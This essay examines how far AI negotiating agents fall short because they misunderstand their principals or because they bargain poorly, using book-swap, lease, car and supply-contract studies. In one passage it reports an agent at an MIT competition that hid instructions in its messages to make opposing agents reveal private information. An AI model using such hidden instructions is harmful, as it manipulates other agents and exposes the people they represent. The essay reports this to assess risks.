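When the negotiator is replaced first, the 61% figure is almost enough to make the conclusion plausible. Suppose that people's values for the books follow a bell curve, and that each agent's estimates combine its person's values with random error. Agreement on 61% of pairs then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 between the agent's values and the person's. If a perfect planner handed out the books to maximise total value according to the agents' beliefs, its improvement over handing them out at random would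 be only 34% of what it could achieve with correct beliefs. This is because the errors are unrelated to what people really want, so they average out. The percentage is the same for a market of ten people or two hundred.

The other 66% of the possible gain is the understanding gap. If the agents did no worse than a random handout, their bargaining gap is at most 34%. Missing information would therefore be the larger cause of the shortfall even if the agents had traded badly, so separate evidence is needed to show that they traded well.

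The margin depends on what the participants would otherwise have had. They brought books they wanted to give away, many of which they had presumably already read, so keeping their own book may be much worse for them than getting a random one. An agent that failed to trade at all could then leave its principal with a loss greater than the 34% limit.

The participants' rankings add further uncertainty, because people can misjudge what they will enjoy, especially if they haven't read the books. If one in ten pairs in a person's ranking is in the wrong order, and these mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, then an agent that matches the ranking on 61% of pairs matches the person's real preferences on about 64%. If one in five pairs is wrong, the figure rises to 68%. At 68%, the correlation would be about 0.54 and the understanding gap would shrink to 46% of the possible gain, so poor trading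 could in principle be the larger cause. The popularity of certain books has the opposite effect, since it makes the agents seem to understand individual tastes better than they do.

Correcting the beliefs first can reverse the conclusion, and barter makes this more likely. Suppose Ana brings a novel, Ben a history book and Chloe a cookbook, and that they value the books as follows:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
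|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (Ana's) | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| History book (Ben's) | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Cookbook (Chloe's) | 1 | 9 | 3 |

In the best allocation, Ana gets the history book, Ben the cookbook and Chloe the novel, for a total of 27. But suppose Chloe's agent wrongly thinks she values the history book at 9 and the novel at 1, and the agents agree only to two-person swaps that both sides like. Ben's and Chloe's agents swap books, so Ben gets the cookbook and Chloe gets the history book. Ana keeps her novel, and the total is 3 + 9 + 1 = 13.

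A perfect planner with the same mistaken belief about Chloe would have chosen the same swap. So if the evaluator replaces the negotiators first, the whole shortfall of 14 counts as an understanding gap, and the agents appear to have traded perfectly.

If the evaluator instead corrects the belief about Chloe and lets the agents trade again, everyone keeps their own book and the total falls to 9. Ana wants Ben's book, Ben wants Chloe's and Chloe wants Ana's, so no two of them can make a swap that suits both. Measured in this order, the understanding gap is −4 and the bargaining gap is 18. To reach the best allocation, an agent would have to propose a three-way exchange, or accept a book its principal doesn't want in order to trade it on. With money this would be much easier, since Ben could sell his book to Ana and buy Chloe's with the proceeds.

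Real agents on a busy trading floor have more partners and may well find such chains of trades. An oracle intervention would test this by giving the agents their participants' own rankings and having them trade again. If the results come close to the best allocation, missing information was the main cause in both orders. If they improve only a little, better interviews would help little until the agents also learned to arrange more complicated exchanges.

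### How a book swap differs from other negotiations

Even if the split between the two sources of error is correct for Project Swap, it may not apply to negotiations over money, where much of the bargaining is about price. Anthropic estimated that in Project Deal, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and bought it for $2.45 less, than agents running on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These differences would cancel out in a market-wide total. In a book swap, an agent can still settle for a worse book than it could have had, but it can't agree to a bad price, which is one of the main ways a weak negotiator loses its principal money.

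Stakes also affect both gaps. Five minutes of conversation is reasonable for a paperback, but someone selling a flat would probably spend longer explaining what she wanted, which should reduce the understanding gap. Her buyers would also have far more to gain from hard bargaining than a colleague with a spare novel, which could widen the bargaining gap. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not made the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents acting for companies might have very different incentives. The same caution applies to a book exchange among employees of one company.

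All the agents in Project Swap ran on Claude. Agents built on the same family of models may reach agreement more easily, and none of the participants had an obvious reason to build an agent that attacked the others. Neither condition is guaranteed in an open market. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in a negotiation competition at MIT hid instructions in its messages that induced opposing agents to reveal private information. An agent that traded well with other Claude agents might do much worse against such an opponent, and its principal's loss would count towards the bargaining gap.

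Other features of the experiment probably helped the agents to understand their principals. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about books, including reviews and discussions of who likes what, whereas the tenant's agent has no comparable source on how much she minds a month between homes. Anthropic's employees are also probably practised at telling Claude what they want. An agent that interviewed members of the public for five minutes about a less familiar subject might well match them on fewer than 61% of pairs. The understanding gap could then be larger than in Project Swap, and tougher opponents could also increase the bargaining gap.

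Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it has a growing commercial interest in the answer. Clubic, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the company is preparing negotiation standards for its agents. The finding that the agents trade well is convenient for Anthropic, and it depends on the company's own choices, such as the benchmark and the order of correction. But Anthropic also published the less flattering result that the agents disagreed with the people they represented on 39% of pairs. An outside team with the participants' rankings, the agents' rankings and a record of the trades could calculate how the shortfall splits between the two sources of error in both orders, and check whether "mostly" holds in each.

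## Why agents misread the people they represent

The agents in Project Swap agreed with the people they represented on only 61% of pairs of books, but that figure doesn't show why they disagreed on the rest. The tenant's agent in the lease example could undervalue the June move-in date for four reasons. She may never have mentioned that her present lease ends in May. She may have dreaded a month between homes without being able to say that avoiding it was worth €120 a month to her. She may have told the agent that only the rent mattered, although she would pay more for June. Or she may have explained everything clearly, and the agent gave the date too little weight. A longer interview could solve the first problem but not the last, so an evaluator needs to tell these causes apart.

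### What people leave out

An evaluator can find out whether a principal left something out by searching the interview for evidence that favours one deal over another. If there is none, even a perfect reader could only guess. The evaluator can then add the missing fact and check whether the agent ranks the deals correctly.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports such a search on interviews much longer than Anthropic's. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions on fixed psychological themes and three to five follow-ups that depended on the answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict these answers from the transcripts.

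GPT-5 correctly predicted a participant's answers 40.0% of the time with the full transcript of an hour-long conversation, and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Always predicting the most common answer among the other participants would have been right 40.7% of the time. The conversation therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and by no more than about three even allowing for statistical uncertainty. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones.

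Claude Opus 5.5 then examined 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. So at most 15% of these errors can come from GPT-5 overlooking evidence, failing to combine it or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Claude knew the participants' answers during this audit, which may have influenced what it counted as evidence. In a second audit, it did not know the answers and recorded which option each transcript seemed to favour. Even where it found relevant passages, that option matched the person's answer less often than the majority answer did.

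The transcripts did contain information about the participants, since they raised GPT-5's success at identifying MBTI personality types from 33% to 54%. But an agent can learn that a tenant is cautious and orderly without learning what she would pay to avoid a month between homes. Moral dilemmas may also be harder to predict than tastes in flats or books, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work, agents built from two-hour interviews did better on survey answers. Their result is a reason to be wary of interviews that don't cover the decisions the agent will have to make.

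When a preference is missing from an interview transcript, the interviewer may not have asked about it, or the person may not have known how to express it. An audit of the transcript cannot show which, so an evaluator has to compare what people write with what they choose.

### Stating preferences and showing them

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people describe in words, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which of the two gives an AI agent a better idea of what someone wants. Their 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum against a chance of a larger one. Each participant then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and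 had to spend at least a minute on the instructions.

One agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's 13 choices, and another received the participant's written instructions. Both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants could earn a bonus from the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. They did not know that their later choices would be used to test the agents, which removed a reason to make those choices match their instructions.

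| What the agent had to go on | Share of new choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| A description Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Choices beat instructions by three percentage points, a difference that is reliable across the group but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Compared with no information, instructions added six points and choices added nine, so the participants' own words helped about two-thirds as much as their choices. The design probably favoured choices, since the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A tenant has rarely chosen between 13 similar leases, though her agent could ask her to choose between a few imaginary ones.

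Claude's description tests for the second source of error, difficulty in putting preferences into words. Claude saw the same choices and writing task as the participant, and its text led to better predictions than the participant's own. A good description was therefore possible, but many participants did not manage to write one. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning.

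Part of the advantage might have come from Claude following its own prose more easily, which would be a weakness in how it reads. A replication with GPT-5.4 makes this less likely. GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's descriptions but only 71% with its own, no better than with the participants' instructions. The quality of the description seems to have mattered more than which model read it, and not every model writes good descriptions.

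Some preferences are harder to describe than others. For example, someone might prefer a certain $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefer a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so the preference should not change under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. Each reversal of this general kind in a participant's first set of choices was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent predicting from instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the agent predicting from choices. Among participants with no reversals, there was no significant difference between the two agents. People may do better to show an agent what they would choose when their preferences don't fit a rule simple enough to state.

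### When words and choices disagree

The third source of error is a statement that doesn't match the person's own choices. The test is to offer her a choice in which the statement matters. If the tenant says that only the rent counts but picks a June lease at €1,450 over a July lease at €1,400, an agent that believed her would negotiate for the wrong thing. Comparing the agent's predictions with those of an agent that never received the statement also helps to distinguish false statements from vague ones, because a false statement makes predictions worse, while a vague one leaves them about as good as before.

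In the lottery experiment, the agent given the choices and the agent given the instructions made different predictions in 25% of cases. With only two options, one of them had to be right each time. The three-point difference in their overall accuracy therefore implies that the agent given the choices was right in about 56% of these disagreements and the agent given the instructions in 44%, so neither source should automatically override the other. Yet when Ellis and Huang gave the models both sources, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of the disputed cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%.

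Participants were not good at judging which source to rely on. Excluding ties, 56% chose the agent that later predicted them better, which is not significantly different from chance. This result may understate their judgment, because with 13 test questions, one lucky guess moves an agent's score by almost eight percentage points. For many participants, the "better" agent was probably better only by luck.

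Conflicts between what people say and what they choose are also a problem for the benchmark. People sometimes make hasty choices they regret, and sometimes describe the person they would like to be. If the tenant says she wants to save money but keeps choosing expensive flats, an evaluator has to decide whether her words or her choices represent her true utility, U. An agent that followed her words would have a large understanding gap if U were defined by her choices, and none if it were defined by her words.

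### When the agent has the facts and misreads them

An evaluator can test for the fourth source of error by giving the agent's notes to another model, a statistical method or a careful person. If one of them can recover the principal's preferences, the error is the agent's. Ellis and Huang ran a version of this test by fitting a standard economic model of risk-taking to each participant's 13 choices. It predicted 75% of the new choices, compared with Claude's 74%, so Claude seems to have missed little of the information in the original choices.

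A long conversation is messier evidence than thirteen choices between lotteries, and harder to use. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that models such as GPT-4o regularly made guesses that contradicted answers they had already received. The models also became too confident too early, and both problems grew as the conversation went on. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers' check would work on any agent. They compared each guess with every earlier answer and discarded the guesses that didn't fit. An evaluator could check an agent's ranking of possible leases against each of the tenant's statements in the same way.

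The principal can also check the model's understanding of her values. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a person choose between two options, after which the model describes in plain language what it infers about her values. She can correct the description before going on. A tenant who cares more about the move-in date than parking would probably notice the mistake if she read "You value parking more than the move-in date", but she would be unlikely to spot it in an agent's offers to a landlord.

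### The same goal, different instructions

If people differ in how well they can describe what they want, some will get worse deals than others through equally capable agents. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, measured how much this difference affects the price of a used car. Participants wrote instructions for one agent to buy a 2020 Toyota Camry and another to sell it, and these agents negotiated with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them.

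Participants' bonuses depended only on how much surplus their agents won, so they all had the same goal, and differences in taste could not explain why some did better. Results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, with clusters at no surplus and at an even split. Participants' personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. A numerical representation of the instructions' wording accounted for 63%. Switching to better models made little difference.

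How well people can get an agent to pursue their goals, which *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls "machine fluency", thus appears to affect how much money they end up with. Personality and gender also helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Someone who bargains well in person may therefore write poor instructions. Similarly, in the lottery experiment, participants who were more comfortable with AI lost less by writing instructions instead of showing their choices.

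This variation is harder to assign to one of the two gaps. Participants wrote a bargaining strategy as well as a goal, and a bad strategy that the agent carries out correctly is part of the bargaining gap. But an agent can mistake a tactic for a preference. Suppose a buyer writes "pay no more than $20,000" as a tough opening position, and the seller refuses to go below $21,000. An agent that takes the sentence literally walks away, and the buyer pays the dealer $22,000. She loses $1,000 because the agent was wrong about her reservation value, so the loss is part of the understanding gap, even though her own wording caused the agent's mistake.

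An evaluator could separate the effects of misunderstood limits from those of tactics by giving every agent the correct outside option and leaving the rest of the instructions unchanged. If the differences between participants shrank, misunderstood limits would have caused part of them. Any remaining differences would come from tactics.

### Which mistakes change the deal

An error in the preference model matters only if it changes the deal. Three cases with the tenant show how much that depends on the kind of error.

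Suppose first that the agent gets the tenant's reservation value wrong, so that all its ceilings are €100 too high. For June without parking, its limit is €1,620 instead of €1,520. If the landlord insists on €1,580, the agent signs, and the tenant is €60 a month worse off than if she had no deal. If the landlord had insisted on €1,500, the same error would have cost her nothing, because that lease was worth signing anyway.

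Agents can also agree to harmful deals even when they have the right figures. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave agents the formulas for their profits in a supply contract. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side, while the strongest group never did.

Mistakes about the order of the tenant's preferences can be harmless. Suppose that five flats at fixed rents would leave her €100, €80, €60, €40 and €20 a month better off than her fallback, and that only the first two are still available. One agent ranks those two correctly but reverses the order of the other three. It orders only seven of the ten pairs correctly, or 70%, but still gets her the best flat. Another agent swaps only the first two. It orders 90% of the pairs correctly but gets her the second-best flat, which leaves her €20 a month worse off than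 the best one would.

The third case concerns the relative weight of two issues. The two sides have provisionally agreed on July with parking, and the landlord offers to bring the date forward to June, at the same rent, if he can keep the parking space. The tenant would gain €120 a month and give up €20, so she should accept. An agent that values June at €70 and parking at €60 has both figures badly wrong but still accepts. An agent that values June at €50 and parking at €60 refuses, so the tenant misses a net gain of €100 a month and the landlord misses a gain of €60. The two agents' estimates for June differ by only €20, but that is enough to make the second agent rank parking above June and reject the trade.

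### Asking about what matters

An agent that can ask only a few questions should therefore spend them on the choices it is likely to face. *BED-LLM* provides a way to compare possible questions. The agent keeps a list of guesses about the user, and works out how much each question would help to narrow them down:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the user's preferences

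Suppose the tenant's agent thinks it equally likely that she cares more about the date or more about parking. Asking "Do you own a car?" gains no information if the agent expects a yes in both cases. Asking "Would you rather view the flat on Monday or Tuesday?" also gains nothing, because the answer would be just as uncertain if the agent knew her priorities. "Would you give up the parking space for a June move-in?" helps the agent learn which matters more to her. If her answer reflects her real priorities 90% of the time, the formula gives a gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, about half of what the agent needs to determine her priority.

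Choudhury and colleagues tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, in which a player asks questions to identify a hidden person or thing. Compared with simply telling a model to ask good questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points, more than doubled it in over half of the set-ups and never lowered it. The method also improved film recommendations. However, a guessing game has one fixed answer, and people's preferences are often less settled.

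Other researchers have tried to train models to ask useful questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) generated questions and answers from user profiles, removed the answers step by step, and trained a model to ask the questions that would recover them. They report that the model became significantly better at drawing out preferences.

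Learning more about a user does not always help, as the hour-long interviews showed. *VISTA* (2026) describes a method that chooses the survey questions most informative about the specific answers it has to predict, rather than about the person in general. It stops asking when even the best remaining question would add little. A negotiating agent using this method would try to predict the tenant's choices between leases that the landlord might accept.

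The lottery experiment suggests that such an interview could be short. With two well-chosen questions, the agent did as well as it did with the written instructions, gaining roughly three points per question over knowing nothing. The other 11 choices together added only about three more points.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful about checking an agent's recommendations. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant that either asked clarifying questions or did not. Some of its recommendations deliberately broke a limit the user had set, but they always respected the preferences users had given in answer to questions. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty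 ones. They were most likely to miss an error when it involved a part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, a tenant whose agent had asked whether she preferred covered or open parking might be less likely to notice that the space it found cost more than she had said she would pay.

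## Bargaining skill when the preferences are given

An experimenter can remove the understanding gap by writing the principal's preferences into the agent's prompt. The agent's preference model, V, then equals the true utility, U, and the two-gap formula reduces to the bargaining gap, U(R(U)) − U(A(U)), which is the difference between what the reference bargainer and the agent achieve with the same correct information. The order of correction no longer matters, because only the negotiator is left to correct.

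This works best when the preferences are simple. If the parties bargain over price alone, the agent needs only its principal's limit, and every euro better than that limit is a gain. With several issues, the experimenter can supply a table of points for every option. In their car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues instead used prompts that sorted each side's own wishes into critical, important and flexible ones, without exact weights. An agent that knows only that the June date is important to the tenant and that parking is flexible can rank the two, but it can't tell that she would lose by trading the date for parking and €60 off the rent. Some of the losses in the car negotiations may therefore reflect an understanding gap.

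### High agreement rates, lower value

Agents in such experiments nearly always reach a deal, but they lose value in the terms they accept. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed 40 negotiation scenarios over job offers and supplier contracts so they could calculate the value of every possible agreement. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, for 3,125 possible packages, and each agent had a private table of the points its side would earn. The sides could trade concessions on two of the issues because each mattered more to one side than to the other. They had directly opposed interests on the third issue, cared little about the fourth, and wanted the same option on the fifth.

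Agents from two model families held 160 negotiations and reached a deal in 154 of them (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one of those deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. This is a strict test, since a single option one step away from the ideal can disqualify a deal. The average loss, which better measures how far the deals fell short, was 20.5% of the joint value the two sides could have had.

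The agents also missed the shared interest in 76.6% of deals, which is harder to excuse. Suppose a tenant and a landlord both prefer a two-year lease to a one-year lease. If the tenant's agent assumes that the landlord wants the shorter term, it may propose 18 months as a compromise, and the landlord's agent may accept the package without mentioning that 24 would suit both. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the incompatibility bias. It accounts for much of the low efficiency figure. Any deal that misses a shared interest could be better for both sides, so at most 23.4% of the deals could have been efficient, however well the agents handled the other four issues.

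Li and colleagues compared these results with a package drawn at random from those both sides would accept. A random package would lose 24.1% of the joint value and capture the shared interest 24.8% of the time. The agents therefore recovered less than four percentage points of joint value by negotiating, and did no better than chance on the shared interest. Dishonesty explains little of this poor performance, since agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5% of the joint value and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be noise.

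Agreement rates are just as uninformative when price is the only issue. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as buyers and sellers against a simulated counterpart. Twelve of them closed between 95% and 99.9% of possible deals, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate but the second-lowest share of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share.

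### Inference, uncertainty and control

An agent can lose surplus because it misjudges the counterpart, because nobody could have judged the counterpart with certainty, or because it acts badly on what it knows. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with TERMS-Bench, a test in which the counterpart is a program with known rules.

Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, and in a third of them no price could suit both sides. The program had a hidden type, which consisted of its reservation price, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). GPT-5.2 put the program's moves into words but did not influence them. With each new offer, the program moved a fraction of the way from its last price to its reservation price. For a neutral counterpart, the fraction was 0.12 plus 0.28 times its urgency, minus an amount that grew with the agent's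 own recent concessions. For example, a neutral landlord with an urgency of 0.5 and a reservation price of €1,280, whose last offer was €1,480, would come down by 26% of the €200 difference, to about €1,428. He would come down by less if the tenant's agent had been conceding quickly.

Since the evaluators knew these rules, they could calculate a reference strategy. In the last round, the best offer is the one with the highest product of gain and probability of acceptance. The calculation then works backward one round at a time, comparing the value of accepting the offered price with the value of continuing. The counterpart's type is hidden from the reference bargainer, so it starts with a probability for each possible type and updates these probabilities after every price and message.

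To divide an agent's shortfall against this reference, Zhang and colleagues ran the same negotiations with different information. In the normal condition, the agent had to work out the counterpart's type for itself. In another, it received a summary of the correct probabilities at every round. In a third, it learned the counterpart's true type. The shortfall then splits as follows:

reference − normal = (with probabilities − normal) + (with true type − with probabilities) + (reference − with true type)

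The three differences on the right are the *inference*, *uncertainty* and *control* terms. All three are part of the bargaining gap because they concern the counterpart, not the principal. The table shows the sums of the published shares for four models, on a scale where the normal result is 0 and the reference is 100.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.20 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
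| Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With correct probabilities | 18 | 1 | 18 | −6 |
| With the true type | 71 | 131 | 100 | 2 |
| Reference bargainer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounts for 18% of the shortfall, uncertainty for 53% and control for the remaining 29%. At the extreme, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed only 2% of a much larger shortfall even when given the counterpart's true type, so control accounts for 98%.

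GPT-4o-mini ended its negotiations much earlier than the other models and closed only 52% of the possible deals. It won 19% of the surplus. A fixed rule won 39%, although it ignored the counterpart and gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. An agent that knows the landlord would accept €1,280 should keep its offers slightly above that figure and continue until he agrees. These results suggest that GPT-4o-mini could not turn such knowledge into a suitable series of offers, so better information about the counterpart would hardly help it.

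Claude Opus 4.7 beat the reference when it was given the counterpart's true type, so its control term is −31%. This can happen because the agent knows the type, while the reference bargainer has only probabilities. The last step of the calculation therefore replaces the negotiator with a better one but also takes information away. Knowing the type can offset bad play, so a control term near or below zero doesn't prove that an agent bargains well. The reference strategy is also an approximation, which might explain part of the model's lead.

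The uncertainty term is easy to misread for the same reason. It does not isolate the loss from lacking information that no agent could have had, because the reference bargainer lacks that information too. Comparing the reference with the agent given the correct probabilities is cleaner, since both then have the same knowledge of the counterpart's type. In this comparison, 82% of the shortfall remains for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, 99% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 106% for GPT-4o-mini. All four models, strong and weak, lost mainly through how they acted on uncertain information. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the stronger models. However, some of that loss was unavoidable, because only the reference bargainer knew the counterpart's rules.

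### Why friendly messages cost surplus

Better evidence about the counterpart can even make an agent do worse. In the main part of TERMS-Bench, half the counterparts sent messages whose tone revealed their stance, and the other half followed the same pricing rules but kept their messages neutral. All 13 models won less surplus from the counterparts that revealed more. The gap ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models.

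The counterpart's rules explain how this could happen. In the simulation, a conciliatory counterpart is more likely to accept an offer if the agent has barely moved, whereas an aggressive one punishes an agent that never moves and exploits one that concedes quickly. An agent should therefore hold firm when it gets a friendly message. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents instead conceded too much when the counterpart was friendly, and also reacted badly to pressure. For example, if the landlord writes that he is sure they can find a solution, such an agent raises its offer when it should repeat it.

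Whether this is a mistake outside the simulation depends on the landlord. A real landlord who writes warmly may lose patience with a tenant who won't compromise, while the simulated one has no such feelings. The penalty also shrank for all 11 models that Zhang and colleagues retested with price histories of real Amazon products, and it disappeared for three of them. In those tests, the agents could see a typical price for each product, which probably made them rely less on the counterpart's tone.

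Accurate beliefs did not guarantee a good result either. Grok 4.20 estimated the counterpart's type most accurately but came ninth in surplus. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds of offers and messages, and some got worse.

### Knowing the other side's priorities

Cosentino and colleagues also told agents how to use what they knew about the other side. Agents were to demand something in return for every concession and to offer the other side just enough to make it accept, so poor instructions can't explain why informed car sellers failed to profit.

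The published averages cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Counting failed negotiations at the reservation value, 0 on the scale from 0 to 1, gives a different picture of who gained:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Deals reached | Buyer's average result | Seller's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Only the buyer | 88% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Only the seller | 78% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
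| Both | 86% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's apparent gain disappears because the better deals came with more failures. The seller's loss grows to about 0.07, more than twice its standard error by a rough calculation. These results come from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller hardly changed the number of deals, and the adjusted figures show a gain of 0.07 for the buyer and a loss of 0.01 for the seller. The size of the harm therefore depends on the model, but sellers did not gain from the information with either model.

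To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the agent's previous one, checking whether the agent had moved towards what it believed the other side wanted and whether it had also improved its position on its own main priorities. An agent that trades well should do both. When Qwen3-235B agents made a concession, their average gain on their own priorities was close to zero or negative, and it was lowest for the side that had extra information. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

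This lack of real trading fits the finding that the final price tracked the first price named much more closely than it tracked the weight either side put on price. If the agents had traded issues sensibly, buyers who cared most about price would have paid less and conceded on other issues, and those who cared little about it would have paid more. An agent that adjusts the opening figure in small steps can reach a reasonable-looking price without using its principal's priorities.

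Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade concessions by requiring each one, before every offer, to name something to concede, something to demand in return and the exact exchange it proposed. When both agents knew each other's priorities, their deals were about as far from the nearest efficient deal with this requirement as without it (0.058 compared with 0.053). The failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations in each group this could be chance. In one negotiation, for example, a buyer proposed a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 allowance for its old car. The seller, following its own plan, offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's undid the buyer's, and neither agent had planned beyond the current offer.

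Information about priorities helped the agents find packages that were better for the pair. When both sides had it and no trade plan was required, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053. However, when one side knew more than the other, it did not claim a larger share.

Without such help, agents understand the other side less well. After each conversation, Li and colleagues asked the agents what their counterparts had wanted. The agents named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and recognised the shared interest only 37% of the time. Models that had only read the transcript did about as well as those that had taken part.

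Part of the problem is that the models' guesses about other people's priorities are biased toward their own. Li and colleagues gave models the same transcript but different points tables of their own, and asked them to name one negotiator's top priority. The models were right 67% of the time when their own priorities matched that negotiator's, and 52% of the time when their priorities were the reverse. An agent for a tenant who cares about the move-in date would tend to assume that the landlord cares about it too, and so miss the chance to trade it for the parking space. Li and colleagues did not rerun the negotiations with the correct priorities, so their results don't show how much value better beliefs would have saved. The car negotiations suggest that better beliefs would recover some of the joint loss, but that the agents would need other skills to recover the rest.

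### Delay, loss-making contracts and patience

Liang and Xu measured agents against a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player makes the best move given its beliefs and revises those beliefs correctly after each move it observes. A buyer with private information about customer demand negotiated with a seller over how much to order and how much to pay in total. The agents received the formulas for their profits, the probabilities of different levels of demand and the cost of delay, but no advice on strategy.

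In 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. Ignoring the effect of delay, they captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and Liang and Xu found that this delay lost them between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. If each round reduces the value of a deal by 10%, for example, a deal in the third round is worth only 81% of the same deal in the first.

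Liang and Xu treat this cost as a stress test rather than an estimate of the actual cost of delay, which is reasonable because software can exchange three offers in very little time. The same negotiations can look almost perfect or wasteful, depending on the benchmark. More rounds could also be worthwhile. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus before the cost of time, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%.

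The weakest models signed almost all the loss-making contracts; the middle group signed them in only 0.6% of negotiations. In TERMS-Bench, even GPT-4o-mini never agreed to a price when no deal made sense. One likely reason is that TERMS-Bench showed the agent its gain from accepting each offer, whereas the supply-chain agents had to calculate their profits from formulas. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent had to account for resale values, handling costs and overheads, and 32.6% of GPT-4o-mini's deals in it lost money. Such losses probably come as much from bad arithmetic as from bad bargaining. Liang and Xu recommend having a separate program check the profit before signing, which could prevent many of these losses.

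The division of the surplus depended mostly on how patient each agent was told it was, which the principal can set in the prompt. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the side that loses less from delay gets the larger share. Liang and Xu's patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. The models' capability, the buyer's type and the choice of who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. A company's real cost of delay is fixed, but it can tell its agent that the cost is lower. The best setting differed between buyers and sellers and from model to model.

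This is strategic delegation, as in the earlier lease example, because the principal deliberately gives the agent a wrong preference model. The patience settings in the main experiments were also common knowledge, so each agent knew how patient the other was supposed to be. If the landlord's agent couldn't see the tenant's prompt, it might not believe that the tenant was in no hurry, and her advantage could be much smaller.

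### What supplied preferences leave out

These experiments measure only two of the four values that a full analysis needs. They show how well the agent and the reference bargainer do with the true preferences, but not how well either would do with the agent's understanding of them. So they can't show whether a misunderstanding hurts the outcome more or less when the negotiator is skilled.

Each agent in TERMS-Bench received its exact limit, so the ranking does not show which model would be best at finding that limit in an interview. The interview might matter more than the bargaining. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 differ by nine percentage points of surplus, or about €21 on a lease with a surplus of €240, while setting the tenant's limit €60 too low moved the rent by €30 when the parties split the surplus evenly. Likewise, the strongest supply-chain models avoided loss-making contracts because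 they had the right profit formulas. An agent with out-of-date costs could calculate a profit on a loss-making contract and sign it.

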